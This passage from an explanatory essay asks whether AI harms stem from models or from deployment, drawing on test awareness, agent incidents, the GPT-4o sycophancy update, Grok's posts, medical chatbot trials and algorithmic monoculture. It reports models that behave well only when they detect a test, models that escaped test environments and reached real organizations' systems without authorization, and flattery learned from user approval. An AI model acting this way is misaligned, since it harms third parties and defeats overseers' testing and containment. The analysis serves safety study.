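Showing this is harder if models can tell when they are being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior, and that it had recognized it was being tested. According to Kutasov and colleagues, its blackmail rate was low partly because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios similar to the blackmail test. They found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

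Neither explanation is reassuring about how Sonnet 4.5 would behave in a real office. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test has a stable disposition, but not the one the test was meant to measure. The same problem could affect some of the encouraging results. OpenAI says its experiment did not control for the possibility that the extra documents made models better at spotting tests instead of better behaved.

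A test setting is itself a small deployment structure, with its own instructions, tools and apparent users. Model-level evaluation can vary these, but it measures a disposition only in settings that the testers thought of and that are realistic enough for the model to behave as it would in deployment.

### Agents see more than chatbots did

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay was about models that wrote text for a person to use. An AI agent may also choose the targets, send the email, build the web page behind the link and collect the passwords that victims type in. An agent that does all this has evidence that the email is phishing, so it can refuse without also refusing ordinary emails. The argument that models lack context is therefore weaker for agents than it was for chatbots in 2024.

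A model can still miss a phishing attack because an attacker can divide the work. One agent can write the email and another can build the web page, and neither needs access to the other's work. An attacker can also lie, for instance by claiming that the targets are employees who agreed to a security drill. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes using context that is harder to fake, such as checks on a user's identity or institution. This would help with some dangerous requests, but the model would be relying on checks that someone else does in the deployment.

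Giving a model more context also creates a security risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system with enough access to judge a user's intentions would violate the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have access only to what its job requires. An agent that reads all of someone's messages to check that a request is innocent could leak them if an attacker took control of it.

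Agents also cause harm by doing things their users didn't want, which the phishing argument was not meant to cover. In these cases there may be no malicious person whose intentions the model needs to guess, so the model's own judgment and restraint matter more, as several accidents in 2026 showed.

### The agents that left their test environments

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On July 30, after Anthropic had searched its own records, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment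 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

In Anthropic's four cases, the testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left it connected. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident on August 4. In that incident, the testers deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

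McDermid and colleagues explain that developers can argue an AI system is safe because the model is unable to do serious harm, because controls would stop it, or because it can be trusted not to do harm even if it could. In 2026, the models were clearly able to do serious harm. Anthropic attributes both its own cases and the institute's to failures of the other two protections. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

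The balance between containment and model differs from case to case:

- In Anthropic's four cases, the misconfiguration explains why Claude reached real systems instead of simulated ones. A working barrier would have prevented the harm whatever the model's disposition. But a model that stopped to check whether its targets were real might also have prevented it.
- At the AI Security Institute, the connection was deliberate, so no barrier failed. The testers' decision explains why harm was possible, and the model's conduct explains why it went outside the exercise when it could have stayed within it. This is the strongest evidence of a disposition, although most of the runs had no such actions.
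- In OpenAI's case, the models themselves defeated the barrier. The flaw was in the environment, but it would have done no harm there if the models had lacked the skill to exploit it or had not tried.

The measured rate of overstepping depends heavily on the setting. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At the institute, the rate was about one in five. The models, tasks and opportunities to overstep differed, so the two rates aren't a fair comparison of models, and neither is a general rate at which Claude oversteps.

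The false information Claude received complicates the diagnosis. Attacking a system one believes is simulated is less serious than knowingly attacking a real one. Recognizing an ethics test seems to make models behave better, but believing in a simulation could make an attack look permissible. Investigators therefore need to know what a model believed. Lindsey says such questions are now a large part of his team's work, and warns that models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less evidence.

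According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree on whether the newer models were better trained or recognized the test. Better training should also improve behavior in ordinary use, but the improvement may not carry over if the models were responding to the test.

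Containment was quicker to fix, and the institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. But many customers use agents because they can browse the web, send messages and change files, so an office assistant sealed off like a test environment would be of little use. The more an agent's job requires open access, the more its safety depends on the model's disposition.

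### Sorting the harms

The following list runs from harms that depend mostly on the model to harms that depend mostly on deployment. The order reflects what explains each harm, and a harm explained mostly by one is sometimes best remedied by changing the other.

- Content that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children, belongs with the model. The output is harmful whoever asks for it, so a model needs no further context to refuse.
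- False answers to factual, legal or medical questions belong mostly with the model, because the same error can reach users of many products. How much damage it does depends on whether people rely on the answer or check it.
- Unwanted actions by agents belong with both. A tendency to overstep can follow the model from one product to another, but permissions and barriers determine what the agent can reach.
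- Attacks that use a model's hacking or scientific skill also belong with both. The capability is in the model, while the harm depends on who has access and how well the targets can defend themselves.
- Unfair scores, like those of the health algorithm that predicted cost, belong with the match between a model and its use, since those scores were biased only as a measure of need.
- Sexual images of adults who have not consented belong mostly outside the model, because consent is a fact about people that the model can't see. The remedy can still be in the model, since refusing all such images costs relatively little.
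- Phishing emails, misleading uses of true information and cheating on homework belong mostly outside the model, because the same output has many legitimate uses. An agent that carries out the whole scheme is an exception, since it can see what the output is for.
- Accidents in which every part meets its specification, like the hypothetical dosing error, belong with deployment. The fault is in how the parts fit together, so a better score for the model would not have prevented it.

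## What do incident records and trials show about where harms come from?

The list above sorts harms by type, but it doesn't show how often each type occurs or whether a model's test scores would have predicted it. Incident records, companies' accounts of their own failures and randomized trials provide some evidence on both points. Their results can look much worse than a model-level evaluation would suggest, even when the evaluation has no errors, and simple arithmetic shows how.

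### How two models can swap places

A model-level evaluation averages harm over the settings that its designers chose. Let h(m, s) be the average harm that model m does in setting s, and q(s) the share of the test that takes place in that setting. The model's score is

T(m) = Σ q(s) × h(m, s).

Real harm is an average over the settings in which people actually use the model. If p(s) is the share of use in setting s, it is

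R(m) = Σ p(s) × h(m, s).

Suppose two medical chatbots give dangerous advice at the following rates, depending on how fully the patient describes the symptoms.

| | Full description | Partial description |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 30% |
| Model B | 5% | 10% |

In a test where 90 percent of the cases come with a full description, model A gives dangerous advice 4.8 percent of the time and model B 5.5 percent, so A looks safer. If only 30 percent of real patients give a full description, the rates are 21.6 percent for A and 8.5 percent for B. Model B is safer whenever more than about 13 percent of descriptions are partial. If one model were safer with both full and partial descriptions, changing the mix could alter the gap between the models but not their ranking.

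A developer who knew how real patients write could correct for this by changing the mix of test cases. But a setting that nobody thought to test has zero weight in the score, so even severe harm there doesn't change it. The test may also measure the wrong thing, because testers usually score the chatbot's answer, while the harm to a patient depends on what the patient does after reading it.

### 1,331 incidents involving children

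Incident records start from harms that have already happened, so researchers don't have to guess the right settings in advance. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 public reports in which AI plausibly harmed someone under 18 or created a credible risk of harm. They took 1,143 from the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two team members read each report and chose one primary failure.

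| Type of failure | Incidents | Share | Largest subtype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, organizational or deployment | 779 | 59% | Violation of contextual norms (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model | 196 | 15% | Poor robustness or reliability (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

A use of AI violates contextual norms when it breaks expectations about, for example, safety, supervision or what is suitable for a child's age. My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to its app in 2023, did this when it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Amazon broke data rules, another kind of deployment failure, when it kept children's voice recordings after their parents had asked for deletion. Amazon's case is clearly a deployment failure, because better speech recognition would not have deleted the recordings. Snap's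 is harder to classify, because a model that was more cautious with young users might have avoided the problem in the same app.

The largest difficulty concerns sexual images. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a "nudification" app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. Jiao and colleagues coded this as malicious use, but they also write that the decisive control is over what the generative system will produce. Sexualization and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total. The coders put 316 of these under violation of contextual norms, malicious use or breaking rules and regulations, even though sexual images of children are the standard example of content a model should refuse to make for anyone.

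Moving all 316 incidents into the model category would raise it from 196 to 512, or 38 percent of the total, and reduce the deployment category from 779 to 563, or 42 percent. Some of those incidents don't belong in the model category, because they involve people sharing or selling existing images, which a model can't prevent by refusing requests. But the recount shows that much of the difference between 779 and 196 depends on what the coders counted as a model failure. Since the categories are based on a theory of what causes harm, the totals can't be used to test that theory.

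Jiao and colleagues also report how well their two coders agreed. Both coders classified 150 incidents before discussing them. Their agreement on failure modes, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This means they disagreed about a third as often as they would have by chance. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. The coders had most trouble telling violations of contextual norms from breaches of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair falls within a single row of the table, so the row totals are probably more reliable than the counts of subtypes.

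The reports are also a biased sample. Journalists and courts notice sudden, shocking events, so a teenager's slow withdrawal into conversations with a chatbot may never appear. Model errors that nobody detects, such as a chatbot teaching a child the wrong method for dividing fractions, are probably missing too. One product can generate many reports, and nobody knows how many harmless uses there were for each harmful one. Recording only the failure closest to the harm also leaves out earlier causes, such as the decision to release an image generator without restrictions.

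Entries in the AI Incident Database name a developer and a deployer, while Jiao and colleagues recorded neither. Naming both parties avoids having to choose one cause and shows whom to ask for an explanation. It is less informative when one company is both developer and deployer, because the company's name then appears twice whether the fault was in its model or in its product. Two failures in 2025 were of this kind, and both companies published explanations.

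### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

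Training produced the flattery, so it was a model property. OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their responses and making highly rated responses more likely. For this update it added a new source of ratings, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on answers. It also made other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

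Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the combined model's mathematics, coding and general quality of conversation. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and with questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Staff also spent time talking to the model, and a small number of ordinary users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. OpenAI had researchers working on problems related to flattery, such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests required for launch measured flattery itself, so conversations involving it had a weight of zero in the formula above.

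The A/B test evaluated the model in deployment, with real users in real conversations. Its result was still misleading, because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. OpenAI judged the test partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that it had added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well.

Some staff who tried the model said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on users' ratings instead of delaying the launch over these impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The model's disposition explains its flattering answers, but OpenAI's reliance on users' approval explains why the model acquired that disposition and why the company released the model.

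OpenAI's first remedy left the model unchanged. On the Sunday night after the launch, it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model before each conversation. OpenAI says this removed much of the harm. Restoring the old model took about another day. OpenAI then promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when its metrics look good.

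A company's account of its own mistake calls for some caution, but this one is fairly credible because OpenAI disclosed an embarrassing fact, that it launched the update despite doubts among its own testers. The account doesn't establish how many people were harmed, or how badly.

### Grok's abusive posts

xAI gave a very different explanation for its failure. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that it runs on the social network X, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and described how to break into a user's house and sexually assault him. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, xAI traced the posts to a software update the night before. The update had reactivated old instructions that told Grok to "tell it like it is", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. It was live for 16 hours.

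The following month, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, wrote to members of Congress that the posts came "not from the underlying Grok language model itself". In the letter, which Jewish Insider obtained, she said that nobody had altered the model's parameters or training data, and that other services using the model were unaffected.

xAI found the responsible instructions by experiment, removing lines and checking whether Grok's behavior changed. This is good evidence that the instructions made a difference. But xAI was changing the instructions while keeping the model the same, so the experiments could not show how much the model contributed. The point about the other services has the same weakness, since they too used one model with different instructions. A better test would have given the old instructions, and the same posts, to several companies' models. If most of them had refused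 to praise Hitler, Grok's training would be part of the explanation.

The members of Congress had raised this possibility in July, when they asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't blame the training data and the model's parameters, given how readily Grok produced Nazi ideology once certain filters were gone. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, seemed to agree in part. In a July 12 post, reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he said he had spent several hours on the system prompt and blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". xAI had also mentioned updating the model in its first statement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

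These explanations are compatible if they answer different questions. The software update may explain why Grok praised Hitler on July 8 but not on July 6. The model's training may explain why a few lines about being frank and engaging led to praise for Hitler instead of mere rudeness. Lim's letter explains only the timing, and that explanation puts the fault outside the model.

It is also less clear what xAI had tested. Lim said the company conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update, but this one reached the public anyway. Either nobody tested it or the tests didn't include enough replies to extremist posts. Senators complained that xAI had released its next model, Grok 4, without any documentation of safety testing, according to Senator Hickenlooper's office. xAI says it has since added pre-release tests, and it now publishes Grok's instructions.

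Calling the posts a bug also leaves out a deliberate decision by xAI. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". So even if the July 7 update was an accident, the reactivated lines pushed Grok further in a direction the company had just chosen.

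xAI was both developer and deployer, so moving the fault from the model to the instructions doesn't move it to anyone else. The distinction matters more to other users of the model. Days after the posts, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI that included a version of Grok. A fault confined to the bot on X would not affect that version, but a weakness in the model might, if the Pentagon's instructions happened to bring it out.

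### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Companies write post-mortems about single events afterwards, whereas a randomized trial can show more directly what happens when people use a model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom short descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to say what kind of care they would seek, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

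The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
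|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care, and the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group.

Information was lost both before and after the models suggested a condition. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, compared with about 95 percent when they had the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left important details out of their first message, and only 7 of them supplied more symptoms later. Even when the model named a relevant condition, many participants didn't include it in their final answer.

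Some of that second loss may be due to the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, while participants listed 1.33, so the models had more chances to be right. But participants also had trouble choosing between the suggestions. About 34 percent of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, compared with 39 percent of those in the final answers, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

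The choice of care is closer to actual harm than the naming of conditions, though the gap of 60 percentage points in naming gets the most attention. A patient with a bleed in the brain can survive without knowing its name if they go to the hospital. The gap in choosing care was about 12 points or a little more, and for Llama 3 it wasn't statistically significant. The models alone chose the right care only a little over half the time, so much of the problem existed before any member of the public was involved. All four groups, including the control group, tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

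The transcripts don't support blaming only the users. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed in the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, who deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the patient's history alone led doctors to the diagnosis they finally accepted in 66 of 80 cases. The same gap could therefore be attributed to users giving too little information or to the model not asking for it. The gap appears only when people use the model, but training the model to ask better questions might still be the best way to close it.

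Ordinary tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, chosen to match the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while people using it scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

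The trial also has limits. Its participants weren't ill, so they had no pain or fear to motivate them and no symptoms of their own to examine. They also used the chatbot alone, so the results don't show what would happen in a clinic where a nurse reads the conversation.

### Newer models and newer trials

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and companies have released several generations of models since then. Better models may well have narrowed the gap, but it could be much the same if people still omit symptoms and overlook good advice.

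Tests without human users give mixed evidence about progress in the models themselves. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, asking each model about each case ten times. The best model was right 78 percent of the time, and newer models were not better overall. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The product recognized classic emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended too little care in 52 percent of emergencies, for example by telling patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to seek care within a day or two. Both tests supplied the details of each case, so users leaving out information can't explain the errors.

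The same study found that in borderline cases, the odds of a different recommendation were almost 12 times higher when the description mentioned friends or family playing down the symptoms. Most of the changes were toward less urgent care. This susceptibility is a model property, but it does harm only when someone close to the patient is dismissing the symptoms, so a benchmark that never mentions friends or family would not detect it.

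Researchers have also started to study chatbots with real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. Most people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home also have no doctor ready to step in, as these patients did, so the result is evidence about the chatbot and its supervision together.

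*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a randomized trial at 16 clinics in Kenya that compared consultations with and without a model's support. This kind of comparison can show whether adding the model to these clinics helps patients. To separate the model's contribution from that of the clinics' procedures, researchers would also have to vary the model or the procedures.

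Comparing two interfaces to similar software could help isolate the effect of deployment. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 uses of Symptomate, a public website where people could check their symptoms through either a fixed questionnaire or a chatbot. But visitors chose which one to use, and those who chose the chatbot may differ in age or health from those who chose the questionnaire. Any difference in what they did next could therefore come from the people instead of the interface.

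### Advice that is safe for one person and dangerous for another

In Bean and colleagues' trial, everyone given the same scenario had the same imaginary illness and medical history. Real users differ, so the same answer can be harmless to one and dangerous to another. For instance, advice to skip breakfast to lose weight may suit a healthy person but endanger someone who takes insulin.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects safety scores. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be in debt, chronically ill and isolated. Another AI model then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally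 safe), once without information about the user and once with a profile.

Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, they scored 5 or 6. The pattern held for all three models and both subjects. Since the answers were identical, the model can't account for the difference in scores. An evaluation that gives one score for a typical user therefore hides the risk to the most vulnerable users. If the answers score 6 for two-thirds of users and 3 for the rest, the average is 5, or "safe".

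Users often reveal something about themselves, so the researchers ran a second study in which the questions included one, three or five facts about the person. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4 but remained about a point lower than those from a judge without the profile. Choosing the facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than choosing those that users said they would mention. This is not very surprising, because the two lists were nearly the same. For health questions, they shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts.

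The main weakness is that the researchers did not check the AI judge against human experts. A judge that has just read about someone's debts and illnesses may mark down almost any answer. Scores were higher for some of the less vulnerable users, so adding a profile doesn't always lower the score, but this doesn't confirm that the two-point drop is the right size. The researchers themselves are more confident in the direction of the effect than in the exact numbers. They also used single questions, so a model could not ask about the user's circumstances before giving its final advice.

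### Comparing trials from different settings

When trials of similar products give different results in different places, the difference may not be due to deployment. Suppose one trial finds that an AI tutor raises math scores in schools where teachers lead the sessions. A second finds almost no effect in schools where students use a tutor on their own, and a third finds that university students with access to a tutor get lower final grades.

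If the three trials used different tutors with students of different ages, they couldn't establish that AI tutors help only when a teacher organizes their use, though that is a natural reading and might be true. The trials would also have measured different outcomes, since a final grade is not the same as a score on a math test. The students' other sources of help might differ too, and a tutor may add more where help is scarce than at a university where students can already ask an instructor or another chatbot. With three results and at least four differences between the trials, many explanations would fit equally well.

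Records of how much students used the tutor might not settle the matter either. If students in the second trial seldom opened it, its effect on the average student would be small however good the model was. Low use would be due to deployment if teachers set aside no time for the tutor, but it could be due to the model if students tried the tutor and found it unhelpful. Giving the same tutor to all the schools and randomly choosing which teachers build it into their lessons would show how much difference the teachers make.

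## Can AI cause harm when no model and no deployer is at fault?

A trial in one school or hospital can reveal harms that a model's test scores miss, but it covers only one deployer. Some harms may come from the combined actions of many deployers, even if each uses a good model sensibly. Researchers call the danger of such harms structural risk, but disagree about whether it is a separate kind of risk.

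### Structural risk beside accidents and misuse

People who study AI risk often divide it into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where someone uses a system to do wrong. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They add a structural perspective, which covers how technology changes people's incentives and how incentives change the way people build and use technology.

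The European railways before the First World War are a historical example of technology changing incentives. Their interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this contributed to the outbreak and scale of the war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side having weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines much easier to find, a country that only wanted to defend itself might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve any AI.

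The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 is cited as an example of incentives changing technology. Investigators found that the car's vision software, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, at a time when Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the project.

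Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the structural perspective is most useful when changing one person's behavior would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. The Uber crash is a mixed case by this standard. One engineer who insisted on keeping the emergency brake enabled might have saved the pedestrian, but the same pressure could have led to another crash later.

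### Does the label cover too much, or excuse too much?

One objection to the category of structural risk is that it includes everything, because every risk has structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, largely accepts this. It treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, so asking what proportion of AI risk is structural makes no sense. But we can still ask how much a particular risk would fall if incentives changed. The post's author later commented that harms often come from a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives, and that sorting harms by which of these is "mostly" responsible is confusing.

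Another objection is about blame. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Krueger (2023) says that most of the risk of human extinction from AI is structural, as with climate change. He objects to "accident" because it suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and to "misuse" because it suggests a villain. He expects companies to fall somewhere in between, knowingly taking risks because they stand to gain. The law already has words for this, such as recklessness and negligence. In a comment on the *Clarifications* post, he found it hard to believe Uber's engineers hadn't realized that switching off the brake would make the car less safe.

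Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied to Krueger that "structural" sounds blameless, as if no particular person or organization was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

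People on both sides of this debate worry that the word used to explain a harm will also settle who is to blame for it. But Uber's engineers could have been negligent before the company's 2018 self-driving crash and also under pressure that would have led many others to act the same way. The crash therefore doesn't show that AI can cause harm when nobody is at fault. Harms that come from shared models or from competition are better candidates for harm without fault.

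### Ten employers and one model

Suppose ten employers use AI to screen applicants, and each wrongly rejects 10 percent of the qualified ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is one in ten billion. If they all use one model that makes the same errors everywhere, the chance is 10 percent. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so neither a benchmark nor a trial at one employer would reveal the difference.

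If 1,000 qualified people apply to all ten employers, there will be about 1,000 wrongful rejections whether the employers share one model or use models with independent errors. With independent errors, about 650 people get at least one wrongful rejection, and almost certainly nobody gets ten. With one shared model, all ten employers reject the same 100 people and none reject the other 900. Using different models helps little if they share a flaw. If half of each model's errors come from a shared flaw, about 5 percent of qualified applicants are still rejected by all ten employers.

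Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that this arithmetic assumes each employer hires everyone above a fixed score, so using different models would create more jobs. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether employers use the same model or different ones. With three candidates and two jobs, one person is always left out. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out, whether or not the employers share a ranking. They add that a single model may make discrimination easier to find and correct.

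This is a good reply to the claim that shared models raise unemployment, but it doesn't cover every use of AI. Correct diagnoses, unlike jobs, aren't fixed in number, so a patient can lose a great deal if the doctor giving a second opinion relies on the same model as the first. Even in hiring, it matters whether the same people are rejected every time. An unchanged shared model could keep rejecting someone who, if employers used different models, might be hired the next year. Hedden and Raghavan point out that companies often experiment with their algorithms and that outputs can vary, so how serious this worry is depends on how much the decisions change.

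### A more accurate algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Shared models can also hurt the firms that use them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both used human evaluators.

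This can happen in a small example with three candidates, where only the best is of any value to the firms. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which a ranking's likelihood is multiplied by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. The factor is 0.5 for the human evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, so a human puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm 60 percent. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the best candidate.

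| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.0% | 43.7% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whichever method the other uses, so both adopt it, and each one's chance of hiring the best candidate falls from 44.2 to 43.7 percent. When the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, both firms miss that candidate. With separate evaluators, the firm that hires second may catch the first firm's mistake.

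Neither firm is careless here. Each chooses the more accurate tool, and a firm that gave it up alone would do even worse. But the loss is small, and if the algorithm were accurate enough to put the best candidate first 63 percent of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much welfare a related hiring market can lose, and concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. Kleinberg and Raghavan also measure welfare by the quality of the people hired, so their result doesn't show whether applicants are better or worse off.

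### How similar are language models' mistakes?

Employers that buy from different AI companies may still get similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may occur because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others.

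Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using a variety of models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if each firm had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may simply have been unsuitable. When they limited each firm to one hire and each applicant to one job, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, on average, if every firm used the same model. The favored applicants received several offers and could choose among them.

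In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models from different companies to choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. If the models' preferences had been independent and evenly split, the share would have been about 1 percent.

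Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, which may mean the models got better at the task. But after post-training, the rate was 20.1 percent for older applicants and 14.5 percent for younger ones with the same qualifications. An audit of one model could find a bias against older people, but not how often an older applicant would meet the same bias at the next employer.

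Similar errors also make it less useful to ask several models for advice. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts helps about as much as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different models may not help much more, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

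A correlation is a property of a group of models, so no test of one model or one deployment can measure it. But measuring it need not take much work. Kim and colleagues point out that public leaderboards already contain many models' answers to the same questions.

### Agents that set prices

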